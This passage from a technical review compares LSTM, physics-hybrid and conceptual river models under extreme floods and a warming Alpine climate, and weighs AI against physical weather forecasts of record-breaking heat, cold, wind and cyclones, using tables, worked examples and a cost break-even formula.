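The table compares the two studies' calculated ceilings with the highest flows their LSTMs predicted, in millimetres a day. Hidden states are the bounded numbers that an LSTM's last layer adds up.

| LSTM | Largest flow in training | Ceiling | Highest prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| US basins, 128 hidden states | None above the five-year flood | 83.9 | 78.9 |
| Swiss catchments, 64 hidden states | 183 | 73 | 60 |
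| Swiss catchments, 256 hidden states | 183 | 120 | 75 |
| Swiss and US catchments, 256 hidden states | 299 | 194 | 110 |

A larger network and more varied training data raised the calculated ceiling on the Swiss LSTM's predictions from 73 to 194. Its highest actual prediction rose much less, from 60 to 110, and remained far below floods in its training data. The calculated ceiling therefore tends to overstate how high an LSTM's predictions will go in a real storm.

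Baste and colleagues also tried training with an extra penalty on the largest error. This raised the ceiling to 101, but the highest predictions did not improve accordingly, and the median NSE fell from 0.84 to 0.75. A newer LSTM variant, whose gates can respond exponentially to their inputs, had a lower ceiling of 66. When the researchers replaced the bounded function in the last step with an unbounded one, training became unstable.

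#### How much the hybrid's advantage is worth

The hybrid responded more plausibly to the design storms, but the LSTM was slightly more accurate on the same 201 dates with their real rainfall. The LSTM's typical error was 1.08 millimetres a day, compared with 1.22 for the hybrid. The hybrid also had larger errors on flood peaks in general. Its highest prediction in the design storms was 144, below the largest flood on record.

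The design storms may also be somewhat too severe. They come from rainfall statistics for single weather stations, but both models learned from catchment averages. The heaviest rain at one station usually exceeds the average over the surrounding land. Baste and colleagues accepted this mismatch because they wanted to see how the models respond to extreme input. They did not intend the predictions to be used for designing dams or flood walls.

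### A warmer climate in 918 catchments

Unlike predictions for a design storm, predictions under past warming can be checked against measurements. Bohl, Wood and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid models generalize better to warmer climate conditions*, trained an LSTM, a hybrid and HBV on records from 1960 to 1990 and tested them on 2000 to 2023. The 918 catchments are in and around the Alps, in Switzerland, Austria, southern Germany and eastern France. Rainfall changed little between the two periods, but the typical catchment was 1.4 °C warmer in the later one, and 2.0 °C warmer in its five warmest years.

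Bohl and colleagues tested each model only on catchments left out of its training, in both the earlier and later periods. Both scores therefore include the difficulty of predicting an unfamiliar river, and the difference between them mainly reflects the change in climate. HBV normally needs flow records for calibration, so for each test catchment the researchers used the parameters of the ten most similar catchments. They also ran a version of HBV calibrated on each catchment's own records from 1960 to 1990.

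They used two scores. One was NSE, and the other was the Kling–Gupta efficiency (KGE):

KGE = 1 − √((1 − r)² + (1 − a)² + (1 − b)²).

Here r is the correlation between predicted and measured flow, a is the ratio of their variability and b is the ratio of their averages. A perfect model scores 1 on all three and has a KGE of 1. The table gives the median scores.

| Model | NSE, 1960–1990 | NSE, 2000–2023 | NSE, warmest years | KGE, 1960–1990 | KGE, 2000–2023 | KGE, warmest years |
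|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Hybrid | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| HBV, borrowed parameters | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| HBV, own calibration | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.68 |

The LSTM started out more accurate than the hybrid and lost more accuracy in the warmer climate. It remained the most accurate model in every period as measured by NSE, but its lead disappeared when measured by KGE, and Bohl and colleagues found no significant difference between it and the hybrid in the warmer periods.

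The scores disagree because KGE gives separate weight to errors in the average flow and in how much the flow varies, and the LSTM made both. The correlation between its predictions and the measured flow fell only from 0.92 to 0.91, so it still predicted well when the rivers would rise and fall. But its average predicted flow went from 1% too low to 6% too low, and its predictions varied less than they should have.

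For floods, the models' ranking did change. On the 1% of days with the highest flow, the LSTM underpredicted flow by 8% and the hybrid by 12% in the earlier period, but in the five warmest years the LSTM underpredicted it by 13% and the hybrid by 11%.

The last row of the table gives some reason to doubt that physical equations protect a model from climate change. With its own calibration, HBV lost about as much KGE as the LSTM, although it used the same equations as the version with borrowed parameters. Part of that loss is expected, because its score for 1960 to 1990 comes from the records used to calibrate it. Still, HBV's small drop with borrowed parameters cannot be due to its equations alone, and that version was also the least accurate to begin with.

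#### The dispute over "generalizes better"

In the study's title, generalising better means that a model's accuracy changes less between the two climates. But the hybrid's predictions for the warmer period were not the best by NSE, and they only tied for best by KGE.

In a public review comment on the preprint *Hybrid models generalize better to warmer climate conditions* (2025), Sacha Ruzzante asked what "generalize" should mean. It could mean high accuracy in the warm period, a small loss of accuracy from the cooler period to the warm one, or a correct prediction of how much the river's flow changes. Ruzzante illustrated the difference with a hypothetical river whose peak flow increases by half.

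| | Cold period | Warm period | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured | 100 | 150 | 50% |
| Model A | 90 | 135 | 50% |
| Model B | 90 | 148 | 64% |

Model B is closer to the truth in the warm period, and its accuracy improves between the periods. Model A is always 10% too low, but it predicts the percentage change between the periods exactly. Climate studies often report a percentage change from historical conditions, and Ruzzante would prefer Model A for that purpose. On Ruzzante's reading, the preprint's two criteria would select Model B instead.

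The researchers replied that they would also choose Model A. They thought accuracy should stay stable, and that even a large improvement is a warning sign because it suggests that the model's errors depend on temperature. They did not consider predicting the change correctly a sufficient test, since a model can do so for the wrong reasons, but they added a comparison of predicted and measured changes to the final paper.

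The relevant meaning depends on the user. A flood-warning service needs accurate forecasts in the present climate, regardless of how accurate the model was in 1975. A water company that applies a predicted percentage change to its own measured flows can tolerate a constant error, as long as the predicted change is right.

An anonymous referee in the same public review asked whether such small differences could fall within the models' own uncertainty. The paper's significance tests count the catchments where one model outperforms another. With 918 catchments, they can detect a very small difference if it is consistent. They do not measure how much retraining the networks would change the result, although averaging five networks for each prediction should reduce that variation.

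#### Overreaction to warming

The added comparison supports the view that the LSTM responded too strongly to the warmer climate. This table from Bohl and colleagues' results gives the change in average flow since 1960–1990.

| | 2000–2023 | Five warmest years |
|---|---|---|
| Measured | −4.6% | −9.4% |
| LSTM | −8.5% | −12.6% |
| Hybrid | −7.6% | −10.1% |
| HBV, borrowed parameters | −5.0% | −7.4% |

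All the models correctly predicted a decline in river flow. Over the full later period, the LSTM predicted almost twice the measured decline, the hybrid was only slightly closer, and HBV was closest. The hybrid was clearly better than the LSTM only in the five warmest years. The models with physics had a more consistent advantage for high flows, which fell by 3.6% in the later period and 9.7% in the warmest years. The LSTM predicted declines of 7.0% and 13.4%, while the hybrid and HBV were typically off by less than 1.5 percentage points.

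*On the need for physical constraints in deep learning rainfall–runoff projections* (Wi and Steinschneider, 2024) offers an explanation for the LSTM's overreaction. In historical records, warm periods are usually sunny, and sunlight supplies much of the energy that evaporates water. An LSTM can therefore learn to use temperature as a sign of evaporation. Climate change raises temperature without an equal increase in sunlight, so the LSTM overestimates how much water evaporates.

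They tested this on 212 watersheds, most of which drain into the Great Lakes. They raised all temperatures by 4 °C, left the rainfall unchanged, and gave the models an estimate of potential evaporation, which is how much water would evaporate if there were always enough of it. With an estimate based on the available energy, three bucket models predicted that the typical river would lose 6% to 9% of its average flow, while the LSTM predicted a loss of 20%.

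The bucket models' accuracy depended on their estimate of potential evaporation. When Wi and Steinschneider calculated it from temperature alone, the same models predicted losses of between 17% and 25%. The equations were unchanged, but this input now contained the mistake that the LSTM had learned from its data.

Conserving mass was not enough to correct the LSTM either. A mass-conserving version gave similar predictions with both estimates of potential evaporation, which suggests that it made little use of them. A version that also included the link between potential evaporation and water loss responded to the difference between the estimates much as the bucket models did. The useful physical prior here was therefore a specific relation between energy and evaporation. Nobody has measured these rivers in a climate 4 °C warmer, so the predictions can only be compared with physical reasoning.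 The Alpine records provide measurements, but for a much smaller warming.

In his comment on the Alpine study, Ruzzante also suggested why the LSTM had done worst in the warmest catchments. When a cool catchment warms by 1.4 °C, it becomes more like another catchment in the training data, so the LSTM can reuse what it learned there. The warmest catchments have no such counterpart, so the LSTM must extrapolate to the new climate.

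#### Snow

In catchments where more than 30% of the precipitation fell as snow, the hybrid lost its advantage. The table gives the median KGE for these catchments, excluding those with substantial glaciers.

| Model | 1960–1990 | 2000–2023 | Warmest years |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Hybrid | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| HBV, borrowed parameters | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.49 |

Bohl and colleagues found no significant difference between the three models' losses, and the LSTM was the most accurate in every period. Fewer catchments qualify for this comparison, so it is less likely to detect a small difference. But the medians show no sign that the hybrid was more robust.

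This failure is surprising because HBV and the hybrid contain explicit equations for snow and the LSTM does not. But those equations are simple. They melt snow at a rate proportional to how far the air temperature is above a threshold, and ignore direct sunlight and other sources of heat. Both models also stored too little snow compared with snow maps of Switzerland and Austria. The hybrid's snowpack was 24% too small in the earlier period and 33% too small in the warmest years, while HBV's shortfall grew from 22% to 37%. These figures are approximate because the maps are themselves partly based on models.

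The models had too little snow in winter, so they had too little water to release in spring and early summer. From 2000 to 2023, average flow in these catchments was 14% too low in the hybrid, 24% too low in HBV and 7% too low in the LSTM. Wind carries snowflakes past rain gauges, so gauges tend to record less snow than falls. As with the floods in Oregon, a model that conserves mass cannot replace water missing from its input, but the LSTM can learn to allow for it. Hydrologists who calibrate HBV for a single river often multiply the recorded snowfall by a correction factor. Bohl and colleagues left this factor out because it is difficult to estimate for a river without flow records.

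## Weather forecasts of record-breaking events

Weather forecasters learn within days whether a prediction of unprecedented conditions was right, unlike hydrologists working with design storms. They can also compare physical and purely learned models on the same event. Physical models start from the current state of the atmosphere and solve equations for how air, heat and moisture move. Since 2022, purely learned models have matched or beaten them on most standard scores. Most learned models were trained on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) produces by combining observations with a physical model.

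### Heat, cold and wind records

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, tested physics-based and AI models on weather outside the local range in the ERA5 reconstruction for 1979 to 2017. In each of the 244,450 grid cells covering land outside Antarctica, they found the highest temperature, lowest temperature and strongest wind for each calendar month over that period. Any later value beyond these limits counted as a record, so a very warm January day could qualify even if it would be cool for July.

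In 2020 they found 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. Heat records made up about one in 1,100 of the temperatures they checked. One heatwave can break records in many neighbouring cells, so there were far fewer separate events than records.

Zhang and colleagues compared HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physical forecast, with three learned models: GraphCast from Google DeepMind, Pangu-Weather from Huawei and FuXi from a team in Shanghai. Over all of 2020, GraphCast and FuXi predicted temperature better than HRES at most lead times (how far ahead a forecast looks), and all three learned models predicted wind better. But for record-breaking heat, cold and wind, HRES had smaller errors at nearly every lead time. Its advantage was largest at short lead times and shrank beyond five days. The 2018 forecasts showed the same pattern.

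The learned models forecast too few records and underestimated the ones that occurred. Their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which a record was broken. HRES's error on cold records stayed nearly constant as the margin grew, and HRES underestimated heat and wind records only slightly. Zhang and colleagues infer that the learned models' forecasts have a soft cap near the most extreme local value in their training data, and that physical principles let HRES forecast values beyond it.

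The evidence for this cap is weaker than for the LSTM's ceiling on river flow, which follows from the network's weights. Zhang and colleagues infer the cap only from the pattern of errors. They also tested an operational version of GraphCast that was fine-tuned on ECMWF data from 2016 to 2021. This version also did worse than HRES on the 2020 records, even though its training data included that year, so missing training data cannot fully explain its errors.

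### The forecaster's dilemma

Judging forecasts only on record-breaking days favours models that predict extremes too often. A forecaster who predicts 45 °C every day will look accurate on the one day that reaches 44 °C, because the comparison leaves out the false alarms. Statisticians call this the forecaster's dilemma.

As a check, Zhang and colleagues compared HRES with the operational GraphCast wherever both had predicted a record, whether or not one occurred. HRES still had smaller errors, although this selection left far fewer cases. They also counted false alarms and misses. When they adjusted the forecasts so that both models caught the same share of records, a larger share of HRES's record warnings were correct.

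Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) point out another effect of selecting extreme outcomes in *Beyond the record*. A model trained on squared error learns to predict the average of possible outcomes, and even a perfect forecast of that average will be too low on days selected because they were hot.

Suppose a town's July temperatures vary around 30 °C. The part that a forecaster can predict has a variance of 16 and the unpredictable part has a variance of 4, both with normal distributions. On days when the temperature reaches y, the perfect average forecast is too low by a mean of

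4/(16 + 4) × (y − 30).

The forecast is 2 degrees too low when the temperature reaches 40 °C and 3 degrees too low when it reaches 45 °C. The error keeps growing even though the forecast has no cap. Because the forecast is an average, it also varies less than the weather and exceeds the old record too rarely. Predicting too few records and underestimating the largest ones therefore does not prove that a model cannot extrapolate.

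This effect does not explain why HRES did better. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat extremes* that selecting records favours HRES because it is a single physical simulation rather than an average. But in the example above, a simulation that drew the unpredictable part at random would also be 2 or 3 degrees too low on average, and its squared error would be larger than that of an averaged forecast. HRES must have had some other advantage. It may have had better information about the extremes, or it may have tended to forecast temperatures that were too high, and it did predict slightly too many heat records at short lead times.

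### Two versions of the true weather

The choice of reference data may also have helped HRES. In their main test, Zhang and colleagues scored the learned models against ERA5 but scored HRES against the starting states of its own forecasts, as is standard. Both datasets combine observations with a physical model, but they often contain different records. For 2022, Wessel and colleagues counted 622,799 heat records in ERA5 and 795,818 in the HRES starting states, but only 317,268 appeared in both.

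Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated the 2020 comparison on a coarser grid and varied the reference data. For heat and cold records identified in ERA5, all three learned models had smaller errors than HRES two days ahead when scored against ERA5, but HRES had the smallest errors when scored against its own starting states. For the strength of wind records, HRES was better with every combination of references.

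Zhang and colleagues also compared HRES with the operational learned models on a common reference, but that reference was the HRES starting states. Their conclusion is therefore well supported for the strength of record winds, but for temperature it depends on which dataset one treats as the truth.

A forecast can also be useful if its values are too mild. If a forecast of 38 °C has often preceded 41 °C, a forecaster can correct for the difference. In *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, Biegert, Allen and colleagues (2026) used this kind of relationship to convert each model's 2020 forecasts into probabilities, then scored those probabilities on all days, including those without records. GraphCast beat HRES for every variable, type of record and lead time they considered.

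However, they fitted the conversion to the same year they used for scoring. When fitted only to earlier years, their method gives zero probability to any value outside the range observed in those years. The result shows that GraphCast's forecasts contained useful information about records, but this method could not have used it to warn of one.

### Learned models that forecast probabilities

The learned models in the Zhang study date from 2022 and 2023 and give only one forecast at a time. Newer learned models produce an ensemble of possible forecasts, like ECMWF's physical ensemble. A forecaster can estimate the probability of a new record from the share of forecasts that exceed the existing record.

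Wessel and colleagues tested two of these models, WeatherGen and WeatherNext 2, on heat over land in 2022. They used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if a record was broken and 0 if not. The score penalises false alarms as well as misses, which avoids the forecaster's dilemma. The last column of the table gives ranges for lead times from 12 hours to five days.

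| Ensemble | Brier score improvement over the physical ensemble, three days ahead | Share of heat records above every forecast in the ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | – | 39–45% |
| Physical, with statistical correction | 14% | 9–16% |
| WeatherGen | 21% | 11–21% |
| WeatherNext 2 | 24% | 9–17% |

The physical model's forecasts of record-breaking events were often wrong despite high confidence. On 19 July 2022, London was hotter than every forecast the physical ensemble had produced 36 and 12 hours earlier. The learned ensembles, especially WeatherGen, still gave substantial probability to temperatures near the actual one.

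A simple statistical correction, fitted to forecasts from 2018 and 2019, removed most of the physical ensemble's misses. The misses therefore came largely from forecasts that were too cool and too close together. But the corrected ensemble predicted records too often, and its Brier score was still worse than those of the learned ensembles.

These results also depend on the reference data. Against ERA5, the physical ensemble had the better Brier score for records at some lead times. Against measurements from 5,778 weather stations, the learned ensembles did better, although the gap was smaller. About half of the station records were above every forecast in the learned ensembles, compared with 62% to 63% for the physical ensemble.

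Wessel and colleagues defined records against 1979–2017, but WeatherNext 2 trained on data up to 2021, which may have included local precedents for some of those records. Van Velthoven and colleagues avoided this by using 1979–2021 as the baseline. They tested four learned ensembles and also set thresholds beyond the old records, in steps based on how much each place's monthly extremes vary from year to year.

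Two days ahead, the learned ensembles scored 18% to 34% better than the physical ensemble on heat above the previous record. For heat at least two standard deviations above that record, they scored 55% to 62% better. But only 28 observations in the data were that extreme, and the physical ensemble predicted such heat about eight times as often as it occurred. The learned ensembles' gains came almost entirely from assigning less probability to extreme heat that did not occur. On those 28 observations, WeatherNext 2's error was 18% larger than the physical ensemble's.

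All four learned ensembles also did better on the equally extreme cold events that occurred. The results for wind were mixed, and one small learned model did worse than the physical ensemble throughout. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) tested three learned ensembles on 178 tropical cyclones. The two operational ones outperformed the physical ensemble by a wider margin near cyclones than globally.

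Messori, Lau and colleagues (2026) reviewed 73 studies in *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* and concluded that physical models still forecast record-breaking events better than learned models. But almost all the tests they reviewed on such events used learned models that give a single forecast, so this conclusion applies mainly to the older generation of learned models.

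### Storms with precedents elsewhere

An event that breaks a local record may still resemble events elsewhere in a model's global training data. For example, 40 °C is extraordinary in London but common in hotter places. Counting local records therefore cannot show whether a model has extrapolated or has applied what it learned from another region.

To separate the two, *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) removed storms from the training data. The researchers trained versions of FourCastNet, a learned weather model, on all the data from 1979 to 2015, on the data without Category 3 to 5 cyclones, and on the data without such cyclones in one ocean basin. They then tested the model on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023.

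The version trained without strong cyclones in any basin could not forecast storms stronger than those in its training data. Versions trained without them in only one basin could generalize to some extent from those in another. According to the study's 2024 preprint, all versions were about equally accurate on global weather, so overall accuracy did not reveal the failure. The study provides the most direct evidence that a learned weather model can fail to extrapolate, although it tested only a single early model.

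The rainfall in Dubai on 16 April 2024 shows that a model can forecast a regional record when its training data include precedents from elsewhere. Magnusson, Hewson and Chevallier, in *Unprecedented rainfall in the United Arab Emirates*, report 144 millimetres at Dubai Airport, about as much as normally falls in a year and a half. GraphCast and AIFS, ECMWF's learned model, forecast the event up to eight days ahead, although this amount was roughly twice the largest for the region in their training data.

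*Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) attributes this success to translocation, meaning that the model learned from storms with similar dynamics in other regions. If this explanation is right, the Dubai forecast is evidence that learned models can apply what they learn in one region to another, but not that they can predict a storm with no precedent anywhere.

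### Hybrid weather and climate models

HRES is a full physical model with no learned part and no fallback. It solves the same equations on ordinary and record-breaking days. Its advantage on wind records supports the use of full physical models, but it does not show that adding physics to a learned model would help as much.

NeuralGCM is a closer test of that idea. It solves the equations for large-scale air motion and uses a neural network for processes those equations leave out, such as cloud formation. The network may still have to extrapolate in unfamiliar weather. Wessel and colleagues tested NeuralGCM on 2020 temperatures about 1.5 kilometres above sea level. The model beat the physical ensemble at most thresholds for extreme heat, but the difference was not statistically significant for records.

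*Constructing Extreme Heatwave Storylines with Differentiable Climate Models* (2025) examines NeuralGCM's forecasts of the 2021 Pacific Northwest heatwave, which broke some local records by about 5 °C. The forecast made ten days ahead followed the true temperature for about eight days, then missed the heatwave. Small errors in the starting state could also have caused this miss, so it is weak evidence that the model failed to extrapolate. In a 40-year simulation of the region, NeuralGCM's hot extremes were slightly too cool.

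NeuralGCM has simulated past warming fairly well. *Benchmarking Regional Thermodynamic Trends in an AI emulator, ACE2* (2025) supplied NeuralGCM with recorded sea temperatures and sea ice, and found that it matched or beat physical climate models overall. NeuralGCM reproduced the trend in extreme heat in western Europe and the American Midwest but, like the physical models, missed the drying of the American Southwest and parts of South America.

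A much warmer climate is a harder test for physics-informed models. *Hierarchical Testing of a Hybrid Machine Learning-Physics Global Atmosphere Model* (2026) describes NeuralGCM's behaviour under lasting changes outside its training range as largely unexplored. *Improvement of a neural network convection scheme by including triggering* (2025) warns that learned parts of climate models can become inaccurate or unstable in climates warmer than their training data. Using relative instead of absolute humidity as an input may help. Air can hold about 7% more water vapour for each degree of warming, so absolute humidity can leave the training range, while relative humidity mostly stays between 0% and 100%.

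Another kind of hybrid uses a learned model for large-scale weather and a physical model for local detail. Messori and colleagues describe a test on the July 2023 floods in northern China. A regional physical model gave useful forecasts of 400 millimetres of rain 8.5 days ahead when it took its surrounding weather from Pangu-Weather, compared with three days ahead when it used an American physical model. This is a large gain, but it comes from one event.

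### Choosing between learned and physical forecasts

Zhang and colleagues recommend running learned and physical models in parallel. Some major forecasting centres already use both, as forecasting researcher Leonardo Olivetti notes in *Traditional models still 'outperform AI' for extreme weather forecasts* (Tandon, 2026). ECMWF, for example, has a learned model, AIFS, and a physical one, HRES.

There is less evidence on how forecasters choose when the two disagree, but a comparison of AIFS and HRES suggests one approach. Messori and colleagues report that HRES caught more temperature and wind extremes, while AIFS gave fewer false alarms. HRES was therefore more valuable where protection is cheap compared with the damage it prevents, and AIFS was more valuable where protection is expensive. The better model also varied with location and the quantity being forecast.

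Suppose ten storms would each cause 100 in damage without protection. One model predicts eight of them and gives 30 false alarms, while the other predicts six and gives ten false alarms. The table shows the total cost of protection and damage.

| Cost of protection per warning | Model with more warnings | Model with fewer warnings |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 38 × 5 + 2 × 100 = 390 | 16 × 5 + 4 × 100 = 480 |
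| 20 | 38 × 20 + 2 × 100 = 960 | 16 × 20 + 4 × 100 = 720 |

Forecasters can also rely on different models for different parts of a forecast. In December 2022, a cold front crossed the American High Plains and the temperature fell by 13.8 °C in ten seconds. Messori and colleagues report that learned models predicted the front's timing and location better than operational physical models three to four days ahead, but did not reproduce the sudden drop. High-resolution physical models produced a sharper drop, but it was still too weak. For Typhoon Bebinca, researchers weighted learned and physical forecasts in real time. The combination predicted the storm's path better than the physical forecast alone, and predicted its strength about as well.

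## What physical structure costs in ordinary accuracy

In three of the river tests, hybrids were less accurate than LSTMs in ordinary conditions. Their median NSE was lower by 0.04 in the United States, 0.05 in Switzerland and 0.08 around the Alps. Whether a hybrid is worth using despite slightly worse predictions on most days depends on how often conditions fall outside the training range and how much the physics helps when they do.

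### Where the loss comes from

A physical prior rules out some of the functions that a model could otherwise fit. If the real system behaves like one of the excluded functions, more data will not remove the resulting error.

*From hydrological laws to catchment models* (Xia, 2026) gives an example from Castle Creek in the Black Hills of South Dakota, where some of the rain drains into an aquifer and never reaches the gauge. Xia's physical model had no flow records from the creek, and its description of the catchment did not show this loss. Because the model conserves water, it routed this water down the creek and predicted 2.7 times the measured volume, while an LSTM with the same information predicted 1.5 times.

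A prior can also stop a model from correcting biased inputs. Frame and colleagues compared two rainfall datasets, one of which probably overstates rainfall in the eastern United States. The table gives the median NSE with each dataset.

| Model | Less biased rainfall | More biased rainfall |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| Mass-conserving LSTM | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| Sacramento model | 0.67 | 0.65 |

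The more biased dataset also contained more information about river flow. Both networks learned to use that information despite the bias, while the Sacramento model became less accurate. With this dataset, the LSTM led the Sacramento model by 0.12 but the mass-conserving LSTM by only 0.01, which is within the margin of error.

The mass-conservation constraint is likely to reduce accuracy more where gauges record too little rain than where they record too much, because the mass-conserving LSTM can discard surplus water but cannot add missing water.

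### Why physics helps most when data are scarce

Statisticians divide a model's expected squared error into three parts:

expected error = bias² + variance + noise.

Bias is the error that remains after averaging the model's predictions over many possible training sets. Variance measures how much the predictions change from one training set to another. Noise is the variation that no model can predict. A physical prior usually lowers variance, because the model has less to learn from the data, but it adds bias if the physics is wrong or incomplete.

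Suppose a flexible model has ten adjustable numbers and can represent the truth exactly. A physical law has two, but even its best fit has a squared bias of 1. If both models are linear in their adjustable numbers, the noise has a variance of 4 and there are n observations, each adjustable number adds 4/n to the average variance at the training inputs. Leaving out the noise, the expected errors are

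physical law: 1 + 8/n

flexible model: 40/n.

| Observations | Physical law | Flexible model |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.80 | 4.00 |
| 32 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 400 | 1.02 | 0.10 |

The law is more accurate with fewer than 32 observations and less accurate with more. A residual model can avoid much of this long-run loss of accuracy, because its learned part corrects the law's error as data accumulate. The bias from a wrong hard constraint remains however many observations are added. These comparisons apply to familiar conditions, and both bias and variance can be very different outside them.

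Li and Zhao (2024), in *Role of the water balance constraint in the long short-term memory network*, tested the effect of scarce data in 531 US basins. They trained an ordinary LSTM and a mass-conserving one separately for each basin on one to 15 years of records, with ten random starts each. With three years of data, the constraint made the results more consistent between runs in 85% of basins. All ten runs used the same training data, so this shows that the constrained model depended less on its random start, not that it varied less between training sets.

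Li and Zhao also trained the models on each basin's driest years and tested them on its wettest. They judged transfer by how much accuracy changed between dry and wet test years, and the constraint improved it in 67% of the 475 basins with complete records. Because this measure tracks the change in accuracy, the result does not show that the constrained model was more accurate in the wet years.

An anonymous referee of Li and Zhao's preprint objected that an LSTM trained on a single basin performs poorly, so the constraint may only have made up for poor training. This fits the bias–variance account, in which physics substitutes for missing data, but it matters to a forecaster who could add records from other rivers instead. When Frame and colleagues trained on all 531 basins together, the same constraint brought no overall gain.

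Results from engineering are mostly similar. Braun and colleagues report that few studies of machine health vary the amount of training data, but those that do generally find that including physics helps models stay accurate with less data. The wave-loading hybrid, trained on about 75 seconds of measurements, beat the purely learned model in both familiar and unfamiliar conditions. The crystallisation model of Nai and colleagues is an exception. Giving moderate weight to slightly wrong physics helped with 60 training batches but made little difference with ten or fewer.

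### When the exchange pays

Suppose that a hybrid's average error is larger than a purely learned model's by a in ordinary conditions and smaller by b under shift. If shift occurs in a fraction p of cases, the hybrid's average advantage is

pb − (1 − p)a.

This is positive when

p > a/(a + b).

With a = 0.04 and b = 0.20, the threshold is 0.04/0.24, so the hybrid performs better overall only if more than one case in six is unfamiliar. Few users face unfamiliar conditions that often.

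Errors under shift may do more damage, though, as when a forecast misses a flood that overtops a dam. If each unit of error matters w times as much under shift, the condition becomes

p > a/(a + wb).

With w = 10, the threshold falls to 0.04/2.04, or about one case in fifty. If shift occurs once in a hundred cases, the hybrid is worth using only when w is at least about 20.

When b is zero, the threshold is 1, so the hybrid would have no advantage even if shift were always present. When b is negative, the hybrid is worse in both conditions, so it remains the worse choice however often shift occurs and however large w is.

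In the Alpine tests, the answer depends on the measure. On overall NSE and KGE, the hybrid was no better than the LSTM in the warmest years, so b was zero or negative. On the 1% of days with the highest flow, the hybrid underpredicted flow by 4 percentage points more than the LSTM in the cooler period and 2 points less in the warmest years. The threshold on this measure is therefore 4/6, or two cases in three. Shifts that frequent are plausible under lasting warming, because once-exceptional conditions become normal.

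The formula depends on b, which is hard to estimate before the unfamiliar conditions arrive. Suppose an engineer thinks the law is equally likely to hold, which would make b 0.20, or to fail, which would make it −0.10. Using the average of 0.05 instead of 0.20 raises the threshold from one case in six to four in nine.

### River models that reduce the cost

Two river models from late 2026 suggest that much of the usual accuracy cost comes from incomplete physics and can therefore shrink.

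Xia started with a simple model that conserves water and improved it step by step, with help from AI agents. Each step began with an error in the predictions and added a process from the hydrological literature that might explain the error. The final model, CaRT+, has 35 parameters for each catchment. A network sets them once from the catchment's characteristics, and physical equations then produce the predictions. The table gives median NSE for 2011 to 2019, years that Xia did not use to fit the models. The HBV hybrid is similar to the one in the earlier tests.

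| Catchments | CaRT+ | LSTM | HBV hybrid | CaRT+, average of three runs | LSTM, average of three runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 602 in Britain | 0.863 | 0.869 | 0.832 | 0.866 | 0.879 |
| 593 in the United States | 0.765 | 0.751 | 0.713 | 0.774 | 0.781 |
| 505 in Australia | 0.778 | 0.762 | 0.748 | 0.784 | 0.788 |

As a single model, CaRT+ matched the LSTM on all three continents, including Australia, whose data Xia had not used to design it. When Xia averaged the predictions of three training runs, the LSTM became slightly more accurate than CaRT+. Averaging removed more of the LSTM's error because its runs differed from one another about four times as much, probably because CaRT+'s physical structure makes it less sensitive to random initialization.

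Xia removed the additions in groups and retrained the model to find out which ones mattered. In the United States, better equations for evaporation accounted for about half of the improvement over the simple starting model. One of these equations makes plants' demand for water lag behind the temperature, because spring errors had followed the greening of the vegetation. In Britain, faster routes from rain to river contributed most.

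CaRT+ matched the LSTM's ordinary accuracy but was less accurate under shift. In Australia's dry years, its median NSE was 0.45, compared with 0.52 for the LSTM and 0.40 for the HBV hybrid. In Australian catchments left out of training, it scored 0.61 and the LSTM 0.69. On these tests, a was about zero and b was negative. The dry years were only a mild shift, since Xia defined them as the driest quarter of years between 1980 and 2019. Xia warns that the model's equations average over the conditions in its training period, so a lasting change in climate could make them less accurate.

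*Hourly U.S.-wide flood simulation* (Yang, Lonzarich and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite combination, with slightly lower ordinary accuracy but much smaller errors on rare floods. Its hybrid uses neural networks to set the parameters of HBV and of equations that model flow through more than 800,000 stretches of river. On a benchmark set of 492 US basins, the hybrid's median hourly NSE was 0.710, against 0.726 and 0.716 for two LSTMs. For floods expected less than once a century, the hybrid's typical error was roughly 39% in peak height and three hours in timing, against 59% and five and a half hours for the first LSTM.

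Yang and colleagues added a fast route for rain that falls too quickly for the soil to absorb, which HBV lacked in the earlier flood tests. The addition raised NSE only from 0.706 to 0.710, but it reduced errors on flood peaks at every level of rarity. A developer who looked only at NSE might have left it out.

The comparison with the LSTMs does not isolate the effect of physics. The hybrid used a different weather dataset and divided each basin into small units, while the LSTMs received averages for the whole basin. Some of the gain on rare floods could therefore come from more detailed rainfall data. The break-even formula does not apply directly, because the drop in ordinary accuracy is measured in NSE and the gain on rare floods is measured in peak error. A user would first have to convert both into a common unit, such as expected damage.

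### More varied data instead of physics

Kratzert and colleagues argue that a larger and more varied training set is the better protection against extremes. Rain that is unprecedented in one valley may be common in another. A network trained on both valleys, and given data on their soils, slopes and climates, may interpolate where a model trained on a single valley would have to extrapolate.

One study compared a single LSTM trained on 531 US basins with 531 LSTMs trained on one basin each. In the test years, more than 6,000 daily flows exceeded the highest values the single-basin models could predict, but only ten exceeded the highest the shared model could predict. The shared model was also more accurate overall, and its accuracy was still rising when there were no more basins to add. Yet 122 of the 150 LSTM studies surveyed had used data from individual basins only.

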